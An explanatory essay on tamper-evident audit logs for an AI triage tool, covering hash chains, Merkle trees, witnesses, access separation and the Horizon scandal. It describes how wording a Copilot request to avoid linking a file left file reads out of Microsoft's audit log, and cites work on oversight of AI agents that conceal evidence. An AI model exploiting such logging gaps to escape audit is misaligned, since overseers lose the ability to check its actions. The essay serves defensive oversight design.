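Even the slow method is fast enough for the hospital, which rescores 400 patients once an hour. At 242 entries a second, recording all 400 takes under two seconds. Xu's full system handled only three actions a second on its slower machine, which wrote to a USB drive, but at that rate 400 patients would still take about two and a quarter minutes. A company that makes thousands of decisions a second could force entries to disk in batches, but then each decision would have to wait for its batch or go out before its record was safely on disk.

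### When the log stops working

If the disk that holds the log fills up at 02:00, the tool can either halt until someone fixes the problem or keep producing scores without recording them.

Beshane's prototype halts when it can't store a record. Xu's full system also doesn't mark an action as finished until its evidence is stored, and when Xu made the evidence write fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. But that system writes the evidence after the action, so this check can't prevent the action. A hospital that wants no unrecorded actions has to stop the tool before it acts if it fails to store a record of the intended action.

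Xu calls this a policy decision that designers should make explicitly. I think the answer depends on what happens to the patient while the tool is down. If the sepsis tool halts because a disk is full, nurses lose their alarms and a patient could die. A tool that orders drugs can halt more safely, as long as doctors can still place orders themselves. The triage tool could keep scoring, write to a second disk and warn the staff. If that disk fails too, the hospital should at least record when the outage began and ended, so that a reviewer doesn't take a missing record to mean the tool never ran.

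Microsoft had such a failure in September 2024. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that a bug in the company's monitoring software left cloud logs incomplete from 2 to 19 September without interrupting any customer's service. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and periodically restarted the affected software as a temporary fix. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the lost entries came from products including Sentinel and Defender for Cloud, and customers use such logs to find signs of an attack. Microsoft notified the affected customers.

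### Buffers, samples and missing numbers

Most logging software keeps new entries in a buffer, a temporary store, until it can send them on. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, documents a buffer with a default limit of 600 megabytes. Once it is full, the software rejects new entries, which leaves gaps. At 20 kilobytes per record, 600 megabytes would hold 30,000 triage scores, or about three days' worth. The buffer may fill sooner if other programs share it, and the rejected entries are the newest ones, which may be those that describe the fault.

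Joshi discusses a similar problem, where a model produces text faster than a window can read it. The software can let the buffer grow until memory runs out, drop text, or pause the model until the window catches up. Pausing loses nothing, but on a ward it delays the scores.

Sampling also leaves gaps, and a reviewer who finds no full record for 02:14 can't tell whether sampling or a fault removed it. The tool should therefore number every decision before sampling, keep a short entry for each one, and note in that entry whether a full record exists.

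Those numbers show when an entry is missing. If the log runs 8811, 8812, 8814, entry 8813 is missing, though nobody can tell what it contained. Beshane's prototype rejects any log with a missing number when it restarts.

Numbering the entries doesn't reveal any that are missing from the end of the log, however. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test of a log that chained its entries with hashes. The test caught altered entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. The hospital could copy the latest number to another system every few minutes. If that system had already received 8820, a log ending at 8814 would clearly be missing entries. Only an outside count can reveal a run that never got a number, like Zhao's unlogged second score at 02:40. The laboratory's computer, for example, may have logged a query from the tool then.

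### Four minutes on the laboratory's clock

Suppose the laboratory also measured the patient's white blood cells that night, and the result was alarming. The laboratory's computer stamped the result as sent at 02:16, but the tool's record gives 02:14 as the time of the recommendation. Going by these times, a reviewer could not fault the tool or the nurse for not considering the result.

Now suppose the laboratory's clock was four minutes fast. The true time of sending was

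02:16 − 4 minutes = 02:12

so the result went out two minutes before the recommendation, and reviewers should ask why the tool didn't use it. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the laboratory's clock were four minutes slow, a result stamped 02:12 would really have left at 02:16, and reviewers could blame the tool for ignoring something that didn't yet exist.

If each clock could be wrong by up to four minutes in either direction, two timestamps must be more than eight minutes apart to show which event came first. The hospital can narrow that margin by having each computer regularly compare its clock with an outside time source and log the difference. Fourteen months later, someone will probably have reset the clock, and the logged difference will be the only evidence of the error.

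Numbering the entries can also establish their order without a clock. Suppose the tool's software numbers everything the tool receives and produces in a single sequence. If the white cell result is entry 9020 and the recommendation is entry 9021, the tool had the result before it produced the recommendation, whatever the timestamps show. The numbers don't show how long the result took to travel through the network to the tool.

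If the network fails at 02:14 and recovers at 02:50, a log with only storage times will show a 02:14 score as a 02:50 score. The hospital therefore needs to record both when the score was made and when it was stored, as in clinical trials. Dynatrace separates entries that arrive late from entries that arrive promptly but carry old timestamps, because the two have different causes, and a reviewer needs to do the same. An old timestamp on an entry that arrived promptly may be harmless, or someone may have entered an old time by hand, as patients did in the paper pain diaries.

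### Copilot's missing file names

An entry can have the right number and time but lack the most important field. Audit log entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions from a company's files, had this fault for months. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes the fault from the perspective of Zack Korman, who discovered it while testing a product that relied on Microsoft's audit log.

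When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally shows that Copilot read it for that employee. On 4 July 2025, Korman noticed that the file was sometimes missing from the log. He found he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Copilot then produced only an empty log entry. *Auditable Agents* would call such an action covered but not recoverable, because the log shows that something happened but doesn't contain enough to reconstruct it.

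An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read files unnoticed, but Korman came across it by accident, so honest users probably triggered it too. By design, the log records Copilot's file reads as Copilot interactions rather than ordinary file accesses, so there was no second entry to fill the gap. If the storage system had separately logged each file it gave Copilot, there would have been a record however the employee worded the request.

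Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft told him it would not issue a public vulnerability number and had no plans to tell customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an independent test of the repaired Copilot. The tester asked it to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it, and the log listed the files Copilot had read. This was only one test, but it used the kind of request that had caused the fault. The fix does not correct older logs, which may still have gaps their owners don't know about.

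A logging gap can also return after it has been fixed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examines a related Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents. In August and September 2025, the product failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including one that could switch off the logging of an agent's conversations. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by early October, but by mid-November two kinds of change were missing from the logs again. In March 2026, Datadog still couldn't get those two to appear consistently, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

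The documentation had listed all four changes as logged. Datadog found the gap by making the changes, waiting 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, and searching the log for the changes. The hospital could do the same after every update by running an invented patient through the triage tool and checking the next day that the record contains every field.

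## Making later changes detectable

The hospital holds the 02:14 record for 14 months before the review opens, and for almost all of that time it knows that the patient died. Someone with an administrator's password could change the 4% to 1%, making the nurse's acceptance look safer, or to 12%, making it look as if the nurse had ignored an alarm. Cryptography can let an outsider discover that the record was changed, though it can't prevent the change.

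### From one hash to a chain

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint, or hash, whether the input is a single temperature or a year of charts. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require such functions to be easy to compute. They also require that nobody can, in practice, find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash.

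If an outsider holds the hash of the 02:14 record, a reviewer can hash the hospital's copy again and compare the two hashes. But holding millions of separate hashes is awkward, and they don't show the order of the records. With a hash chain, the outsider can hold just the last hash, which depends on every entry in the log and on their order. Haber and Stornetta proposed such a chain for a service that dates documents.

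SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. It combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 3, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The log contains four scores from that night: 7%, 4% (our patient), 12% and 9%. For each entry, the first number is the previous entry's hash, or 0 for the first entry, and the second number is the score.

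| Entry | Score | Original hash | Hash after changing 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7 × 0 + 3 × 7 = 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 4% | 7 × 21 + 3 × 4 = 159, keep 59 | 7 × 21 + 3 × 1 = 150, keep 50 |
| 3 | 12% | 7 × 59 + 3 × 12 = 449, keep 49 | 7 × 50 + 3 × 12 = 386, keep 86 |
| 4 | 9% | 7 × 49 + 3 × 9 = 370, keep 70 | 7 × 86 + 3 × 9 = 629, keep 29 |

The first hash still matches and the other three don't. A reviewer who has only the number 70, written on paper that night, can recompute the chain from the altered log, get 29 and know that something has changed. The reviewer can't tell from the 70 what the original score was.

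### A tree with one root

Checking a chain is slow because, to show that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the hospital might have to hand over everything between that entry and the last hash the reviewer trusts. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) shortened the proof by arranging the hashes in a tree, as Ralph Merkle had done earlier for a directory of encryption keys.

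In a Merkle tree, every record has its own hash. Each layer above combines the hashes below it in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. With the toy rule, a record's own hash is 3 times its score. The first pair then gives 7 × 21 + 3 × 12 = 183, which reduces to 83. The second gives 7 × 36 + 3 × 27 = 333, which reduces to 33. The root is 7 × 83 + 3 × 33 = 680, which reduces to 80.

| Layer | Original | After changing 4% to 1% |
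|---|---|---|
| Record hashes | 21, 12, 36, 27 | 21, **3**, 36, 27 |
| Pair hashes | 83, 33 | **56**, 33 |
| Root | 80 | **91** |

To prove that the 4% belongs under the root 80, the hospital gives the reviewer the record and two hashes, 21 for the neighbouring record and 33 for the other pair. The reviewer hashes 4% to get 12, combines 21 and 12 to get 83, and combines 83 and 33 to get 80. The hospital doesn't have to show anyone the other patients' records.

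Each extra layer doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty layers are enough for a million records, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof therefore takes

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Proving that a tree-based log contains one of the triage tool's 3.5 million scores from a year would take 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested a tree-based log with 80 million events. They estimated that a plain chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that the log contained one randomly chosen event, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

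The toy rule would be useless in practice because collisions are easy to find, whereas nobody has published one for SHA-256. For example, if someone changes our patient's 4% to 1% and also changes the first patient's 7% to 94%, the root is 80 again.

### Signatures and time stamps

The hospital can sign the root with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key can't pass off a different log as the hospital's, and the hospital can't deny signing a root it has handed out. But the hospital can still rewrite the log and sign a new root.

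In the 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked on how to protect old entries after an intruder takes over the machine. In the construction named after them, the software seals each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to make the next one, and destroys the old one. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who steals the current key can't forge the seals on earlier entries. A verifier elsewhere keeps the first key and can regenerate all the others. *waxseal*, a 2026 software package that keeps hash chains for AI agents, offers this construction as an option.

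This works against an intruder but not against a hospital that kept its own copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach explain that older designs assume the log's operator is honest until something goes wrong, whereas theirs assumes the operator is untrustworthy from the start. That makes theirs better suited to a review in which the operator may be at fault.

To get a trusted time stamp, the hospital sends its root to an outside service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service never sees patient data, but it could sign a false date to please a customer. Haber and Stornetta addressed this by linking the stamps too. Each signed certificate includes information from the previous one, and customers keep their certificates. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into a sequence that other customers already hold. The only remaining fraud would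 be to fabricate a sequence longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's own hash determines which members of a large group must date and sign it, so the forger can't choose friends. Suppose a tenth of the members would help with a fraud and the scheme picks 20 of them. The forger would need to try, on average,

(1 / 0.1)²⁰ = 10²⁰

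versions of the document before the scheme happened to pick only accomplices. If half the members would help, about a million versions would do, which is quick work for a computer. The scheme has to pick more signers if its designers expect more dishonesty.

A time stamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but somebody could have written the record in January and had it stamped in March. To rule that out, the record must contain something nobody could have predicted, such as the previous entry's hash. If the hospital copies the signed receipt for its 02:00 root into the log, every later entry that builds on the receipt must date from after 02:00. The 03:00 root then shows which of those entries existed by 03:00.

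### Witnesses

A witness keeps the latest root it has seen and co-signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one. The check is short. Suppose a witness saw the toy log when it contained two records and its root was 83. After adding two more records, the hospital sends the new root, 80, and the hash of the second pair, 33. The witness computes 7 × 83 + 3 × 33 = 680, sees that the last two digits match the new root, and knows that the first two records haven't changed.

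The best-known logs of this type are public records of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how anyone can search these logs for suspicious certificates and audit the logs as well.

A single witness's signature shows only that this witness has not seen a conflicting log. If the patient's family relied on one set of witnesses and the regulator on another, the hospital could keep two logs and show one to each set. This would be much harder if everyone required signatures from three of the same five witnesses. Any two groups of three would share at least one witness (3 + 3 − 5 = 1), who would have to sign both logs.

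### A custodian who controls everything

Suppose the hospital is dishonest and controls its own servers, keys and clocks. The table shows which layer exposes each thing it might do.

| What the custodian does | Chain or tree that only the custodian holds | Signed roots that the custodian hands to readers | Roots that witnesses check and keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 4% to 1% and recomputes every later hash | Not exposed | Exposed if a reader kept the old root | Exposed |
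| Cuts off the end of the log | Not exposed | Exposed if a reader kept a root that covers the missing entries | Exposed if a root already covers the missing entries |
| Shows the family one log and the regulator another | Not exposed | Exposed if the two compare roots | Exposed if they share enough witnesses |
| Writes a record today and inserts it under 3 March | Not exposed | Exposed if a reader kept March's roots | Exposed |

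The September 2026 tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* support part of this. Its designers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. With only a chain, their checker caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those at the final entry because no later entry was linked to it. The 90% detection rate understates the chain's protection, since only one of the 10,000 positions is vulnerable. However, that position always holds the newest entry, which may be the one somebody wants to remove.

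Adding a Merkle tree brought detection of edits and deletions to 100%. Neither the chain nor the tree detected a fork, in which two logs share a beginning and then diverge, because each branch is valid on its own. The checker caught all ten forks once it could compare them with roots stored outside the system. It raised no false alarms in these tests.

The checker caught the edits in these tests because the altered entries no longer matched hashes stored elsewhere in the system. The tests did not include a determined custodian, who could have recomputed those hashes too. According to the *waxseal* documentation, anyone with write access can rebuild a plain chain from the altered entry onwards. Most of the protection against tampering by the hospital itself comes from the roots that other people hold.

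Those people also have to use them. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, whatever its structure. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and the programs that add entries must pass the resulting roots to auditors immediately, before anyone can persuade the programs' owners to help hide a change.

None of these layers exposes an entry that was false from the start or a run that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests a partial remedy for missing entries, which its designers have not built. The program that relays the AI's requests would run on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so an outsider could check that nobody had swapped in a program that skips entries. Certificate Transparency aims for browsers eventually to refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. Similarly, the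 nurse's screen could refuse to show any score that arrives without a receipt from the log. This would make an unlogged score hard to use, though it wouldn't ensure that logged scores are correct.

### How long a change can stay hidden

If the hospital publishes a root every hour, it publishes the one covering the 02:14 entry at 03:00. For those 46 minutes, it could alter the entry without contradicting anything an outsider holds. If it publishes once a day at midnight, it has 21 hours and 46 minutes.

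Once a root is published, any change to the records it covers will conflict with it, but the change will be found only when someone compares the log with the root. A change can go unnoticed for up to a week if a witness compares the whole log with its saved roots every Sunday, and could go unnoticed for 14 months if nobody compares them until the review.

Even the daily schedule would have protected this record from anyone reacting to the death, because the patient died two days later. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable", meaning that the motive or knowledge needed to alter them appears only long after they were written. Their example is a company that stamps all its documents every day, so that by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them.

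Many hospital records are less safe than that. If the patient had collapsed at 06:00, the staff would have had 18 hours to alter the record before a root was published at midnight. With hourly publication, the root would have been published at 03:00, three hours before the collapse, and any later change would have been detectable. Publishing hourly adds little data, because a root is 32 bytes however many records it covers.

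### Where to keep the roots

The hospital could keep its roots in write-once storage, on a public blockchain, or with witnesses. Write-once storage lets users add new data but not change existing data. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single party can easily rewrite it.

| | Write-once storage | Public blockchain | Witnessed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a reviewer must trust | The hospital, or whoever controls the storage | The network that maintains the ledger | Enough of the witnesses |
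| Cost | The storage itself | About $20 a year for hourly roots on a cheap network, or about $60,000 on Ethereum's main one | Small per root, but somebody must recruit and run the witnesses |
| How it fails | An insider gets around the controls or replaces the device | The network is unavailable, fees jump, or the hospital delays publishing | Witnesses collude, go offline or see different logs |

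The blockchain costs are rough estimates based on prices in *Agent Flight Recorder*, which measured how much computation each root needed on a test network and assumed typical fees. At those fees, publishing one root costs about $6.89 on Ethereum's main network and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The hospital would publish 8,760 roots a year.

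The main argument for a blockchain is that the parties don't need to agree on a neutral referee before a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* accepts that write-once storage is enough for internal checks, and that a witnessed log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. It says that only the blockchain version, of those it evaluated, allows neutral verification, but it compares the outside alternatives by argument and didn't test any of them.

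For a hospital, witnesses seem a better choice than a public blockchain. A patient's family can't agree on witnesses with the hospital before an unexpected death, but a regulator could name several for every hospital in the country. They might include a university, a patient-safety body and the regulator itself, which are unlikely to collude over one patient's score. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies in different countries let their AI agents deal with each other and no regulator covers both.

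A witness or a blockchain holds only the roots, and a lost record can't be recovered from them. Write-once storage can hold the records themselves, so the hospital could keep the records there and give the roots to witnesses.

The protection adds little to the tool's workload. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports that each entry took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes with the full system, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes with plain logging. The protection itself therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper's abstract presents the totals as the added amounts. Every hundredth entry took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software then built the tree and signed the root.

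The same tests compared a text search of the log with a search of its structured fields. The designers planted a failure in an invented log and looked for the one safety check that mattered. The text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while the field search returned only the correct entry. This result supports giving each item its own field, although the designers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their format with plain logging instead of a mature audit system.

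### A draft format and its false alarms

AI developers have no agreed format for tamper-evident logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal is not a standard. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026, and the IETF lists that version as having no standing in any publication track. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 and, like all Internet-Drafts, should be cited only as "work in progress".

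In Sharif's format, each entry includes the SHA-256 hash of the previous one. Signatures and outside time stamps are optional, and storing each session's final hash in a separate system is only recommended. A hospital could therefore follow every mandatory rule and still rewrite its log undetected. The format also allows only hashes of inputs and outputs in the entries, not the raw data, so the hospital would have to keep the temperature reading somewhere else.

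The draft's legal claims need checking too. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed that duty. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on AI life cycles, but that standard covers logging.

Any tamper-evident format can produce false alarms, because a hash depends on the exact bytes. Writing 0.04 as 0.040 changes the hash, and so does listing the same fields in a different order. Sharif's format therefore sets one way to write out each entry before hashing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a binary format with fixed rules for the same reason.

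Even in a careful scheme, a software update can make unaltered entries fail the check. *waxseal* describes an unnamed company that added fields to the data its system hashed but didn't label which entries used the new format. Every old entry then failed. If the hospital added a field for missing laboratory results in June, a checker that expected the field in every entry would reject all the entries from March, including the one for 02:14. The family's lawyer might reasonably conclude that the hospital had rewritten its entire log.

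Under Sharif's main rule, a checker must flag a log as "tampered" whenever a hash doesn't match. But the draft also lists crashes and storage faults as causes of a broken chain, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong. *waxseal* labels each entry with its format and reports entries in an unfamiliar format as "unverifiable" rather than as a broken chain.

That distinction is sensible, but someone who alters an entry might also give it a made-up format label so that reviewers blame an old software update. The hospital should keep a copy of every version of its checking program and give outsiders a list of the formats it has used. Reviewers could then test an "unverifiable" entry with the matching version, and treat any format that isn't on the list as suspicious.

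### Renewing signatures as algorithms weaken

The hospital may have to keep the record for longer than its cryptography stays secure. Haber and Stornetta noticed that this is a worse problem for time stamps than for some other uses of cryptography. If someone breaks the hash function behind a time stamp, every stamp that relied on it comes into question, including old ones. A bank's past transfers, by contrast, remain valid even if someone later breaks the method used to approve them.

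They proposed stamping the old certificate again with a stronger method before the old method fails. The idea was sound, but Bayer and colleagues explained a year later that the procedure was wrong because the new stamp has to cover the document and the old certificate together.

The toy log shows why, because the original and the altered version with scores of 94% and 1% both have the root 80. If the hospital re-stamps only the old certificate, which contains the number 80, the new stamp will fit both versions. Re-stamping the certificate and the full log with a better hash function produces a stamp that fits only the original, so the hospital needs the complete records when it renews. An ordinary computer could hash a year of triage records, about 70 gigabytes, in minutes.

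This became more urgent in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to switch to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

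The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so the hospital can't tell whether its signatures are affected. It should probably plan to replace them anyway. Sharif's draft and *Agent Flight Recorder* both use ECDSA, a signature method that isn't one of the post-quantum standards. Sharif's format specifies no alternative, so switching would mean changing the format, which could cause false alarms.

Switching signature schemes once may not be enough, because the replacement can weaken too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had helped to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has urged operators of national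 security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster and to build systems that can swap algorithms easily. For the hospital, that means labelling each signature with its method and budgeting for more than one renewal.

Renewal also has to happen before anyone can forge the old signatures, and outsiders may not know when that became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. A court may later have no way to find out whether someone could have forged a particular signature in October 2026.

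Forged signatures are less of a threat to roots that outsiders already hold. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root in newspapers, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Someone who learned to forge the hospital's signature could produce a convincing new root for 3 March, but it wouldn't match the one in the libraries.

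## Deciding who may correct, delete or erase a record

Witnesses can help expose a change to the 02:14 record, but they can't restore the original. The hospital therefore has to limit who can change or delete records. Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* to argue that occasional audits can deter misconduct by AI agents only if the evidence survives.

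### Who has power over the record

The triage tool needs to add entries. If its account can also overwrite or delete them, a fault in the tool could destroy the evidence of that fault. The hospital, as the operator, decides who gets an account and what the system stores. Its database administrators can often edit the stored data directly, without using the screen where they would have to enter a reason. If the hospital rents its servers, the cloud company's administrators may be able to delete everything on them.

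The company that provides the language model may keep its own log of what the model received, and may hold the only copy of the March version. If the hospital encrypts its records, whoever holds the key decides whether anyone can read them. A court can order any of these parties to produce, preserve or delete a record, but it relies on them to comply.

The table shows one reasonable way to divide these powers. Annotating an entry means attaching a comment or correction to it without changing the entry.

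| Party | Read | Add entries | Annotate | Delete | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nurse | Own patients | By responding to a score | Yes | No | No |
| Patient or family | The patient's record | No | Yes | May ask | No |
| Reviewers | Records under review | No | Yes | No | No |
| Records office | Yes | No | Yes | May propose | No |
| Database and cloud administrators | Encrypted data only | No | No | Only on an approved order | No |
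| Access manager | No | No | No | No | May propose |
| Model provider | Its own log | To its own log | Yes | Not the hospital's records | No |
| Outside key holder | No | No | No | Approves or refuses | Approves or refuses |
| Court | By order | No | By order | By order | By order |

This is separation of duties, so nobody who can take a damaging step can also approve it. An administrator can delete a record only after the records office proposes it and the outside key holder agrees. Permission changes also need two people, because anyone who could make them alone could give themselves every power in the table. The system should log these requests somewhere that the people making them can't edit.

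The number of people who hold a power matters too. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 40 holders, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

With four holders, it is about 4%.

Strict separation can cause problems at night. If the log's disk fills up at 02:00 and the second approver is asleep, somebody needs an emergency account. The hospital could allow one, provided that using it triggers an alert and someone else reviews every action taken with it the next morning.

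### The exclusive-control rule

The hospital's management could still defeat all of these arrangements, because the records office, the administrators and the access manager all work for the hospital. Drug regulators address this problem in the European Medicines Agency guideline, under which a trial's sponsor should never have exclusive control of the data. The rule is older than the guideline. Klingmann and Tofte (2017) list it in training slides on the previous version of the ICH rules, alongside the requirement that the investigator have continuous access to the data reported to the sponsor.

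Under the agency's test, someone must be able to check all the trial data the sponsor holds against a copy the sponsor does not control. The investigator has to keep an independent copy for the whole retention period, including data from elsewhere, such as a central laboratory's results. A sponsor that wants an exception, for instance because the data would reveal who is receiving the drug, should justify it in the protocol.

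Suppose a drug company hires a contractor to keep the data on a central server. Although the data is no longer on the company's own machines, the arrangement fails the test if the contractor isn't independent of the company. The investigator has no separate copy, and the company can give orders to the people who administer the only one. The arrangement also fails if the contractor is independent but the company passes the copies on to the investigator, because for a while the company alone would control what the investigator would receive. The remedy is to let the investigator download a certified copy at the time, meaning one that a person or a tested process has verified against the original.

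The agency also says that before investigators lose access to the database at the end of the trial, they should receive a complete copy with its audit trail and have time to review it. The copy should be usable without advanced technical skills.

A sponsor may use technical measures in place of an independent contractor if it justifies and documents them. The agency's example is an independent, tamper-proof ledger, which it says "may provide comparable security". If other parties hold the hash of every entry, the sponsor can't change the data unnoticed, even on its own server. But, as with witnesses, the hashes can't restore lost data, whereas an investigator's copy can. A ledger therefore seems a good substitute for an independent server for detecting changes but a poor one for preserving data.

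### Options for an AI operator

The hospital's triage tool has no investigator. Zhao points out that, by default, an AI agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. To follow the agency's rule, the hospital would have to give somebody the investigator's role.

One option is for the tool's vendor to hold a second copy of each record. The software could send copies to the hospital and the vendor at the same time, so that neither receives its copy through the other. Because the two could end up blaming each other for a death, each has a reason to check whether the other's copy has changed. But they might also both want to play down a failure that embarrasses them, and the vendor may not want to upset a large customer.

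An independent archive would avoid some of this, depending on who pays for it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale of auditor independence that also suits archives. Reviewing one's own work scores 0, and reviewing work within the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation paid by the party under audit scores 2. To score 3, the highest, an auditor must be appointed and paid by a third party and have enforceable access. An archive hired by the hospital would score 2, and one appointed and paid by a regulator could score 3.

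The same work grades evidence from 0 to 3 and gives a provider's own log only 1. In one example, a company's AI agent checks invoices and reports on its own exceptions. The company then adds a second agent, with the same model family and connections, to redo the checks using the provider's logs. The overall grade stays at 0. The grades are judgments about incentives and evidence, but the example is a useful warning to a hospital that plans to have a second AI from the same vendor review the first one's log.

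The hospital could also give each patient a copy. Patients and their families have the clearest reason to keep an unaltered record, and the copy would contain little they weren't entitled to see. But they may lose it, and a patient who arrives unconscious can't save a file. A patient's copy also can't show whether other patients' records are missing.

The cheapest option is to keep the records in-house and send only the roots to witnesses. For trials that a hospital's own doctors initiate, the European Medicines Agency accepts that data may stay within the organisation, for example with a central IT department that has no other part in running the trial. The parties have to justify and agree on the degree of independence beforehand. The agency also wants backups on separate networks in separate places. These protect the data against fires and many attacks, but a backup run by the same administrators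 isn't an independent copy.

The safest combination for the triage tool would be an independent archive for the full records and witnesses for the roots. A hospital that can't afford the archive could use the vendor's copy and tell reviewers about the vendor's stake.

None of these copies can correct a log that was wrong when the tool wrote it. For that, Zhao recommends comparing the log with a record that the audited party didn't write, in both directions. An entry in the triage log may be false if the laboratory never received the query it shows, and the log is incomplete if it leaves out a query the laboratory did receive.

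### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon case shows the harm that can follow when one side controls the records. In 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches under contract, had to cover the shortfalls it reported. Many said that computer errors had caused the shortfalls, and 555 of them sued.

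Much of the dispute was about who could alter a branch's accounts. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete transactions remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A senior Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. The Post Office could also insert transactions, but only if its user was physically in the branch. It had wrongly told the court that it could not do this.

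Fujitsu broke most of the rules behind the permissions table. For many years its whole support team held a powerful access role, although internal documents recorded that they weren't supposed to have it. The experts for both sides agreed that anyone with this role could do more or less anything. Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off. Staff used the role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day, and there is very little evidence of why. Separate records documented some of the changes, but staff wrote a fair number of these records after the event, and the person who raised a change often monitored it too.

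The subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60. Horizon also gave them no way to record that they disputed a figure, so in the terms of the permissions table they had no right to annotate. They had to accept Horizon's figures before they could open for the next accounting period. They paid shortfalls of up to £150 themselves and could ask for time to pay larger ones.

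Fujitsu kept a fuller record of every transaction than the Post Office's everyday management data, down to the keys pressed in the branch. The Post Office had to request this audit data, sometimes for a fee of hundreds of pounds, and in some cases didn't consult it even when suspending or dismissing a subpostmaster. The management data appeared to show that a subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a transaction. He paid the resulting £76.09 shortfall but denied reversing the transaction, and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data showed that he hadn't reversed it.

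Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of its powers from the court until shortly before the trial. Fujitsu may not have fully disclosed them to the Post Office either, which had made misleading public statements as a result. Evidence from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, brought those powers to light. In 2015 the Post Office had publicly denied having any evidence that computer faults caused losses at the branches featured in a BBC programme. Fraser called that statement factually incorrect insofar as it conflicted with his findings. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for an investigation into reports of another error. A colleague cancelled it the same day, and the emails that might explain why are heavily redacted.

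Some of the best evidence was in Fujitsu's own error reports, written at the time, in which staff referred to bugs they had known about for years. But the court depended on Fujitsu, which held the records, to disclose them. Fujitsu disclosed another 5,000 entries from its log of known errors only in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

Remote access was only part of the problem. Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls on numerous occasions and that the use of remote powers had affected some accounts, but he made no findings about what caused any individual claimant's loss. The poor logs made those causes harder to establish. If a subpostmaster said that someone else had changed the accounts, often no reliable record could confirm it or rule it out.

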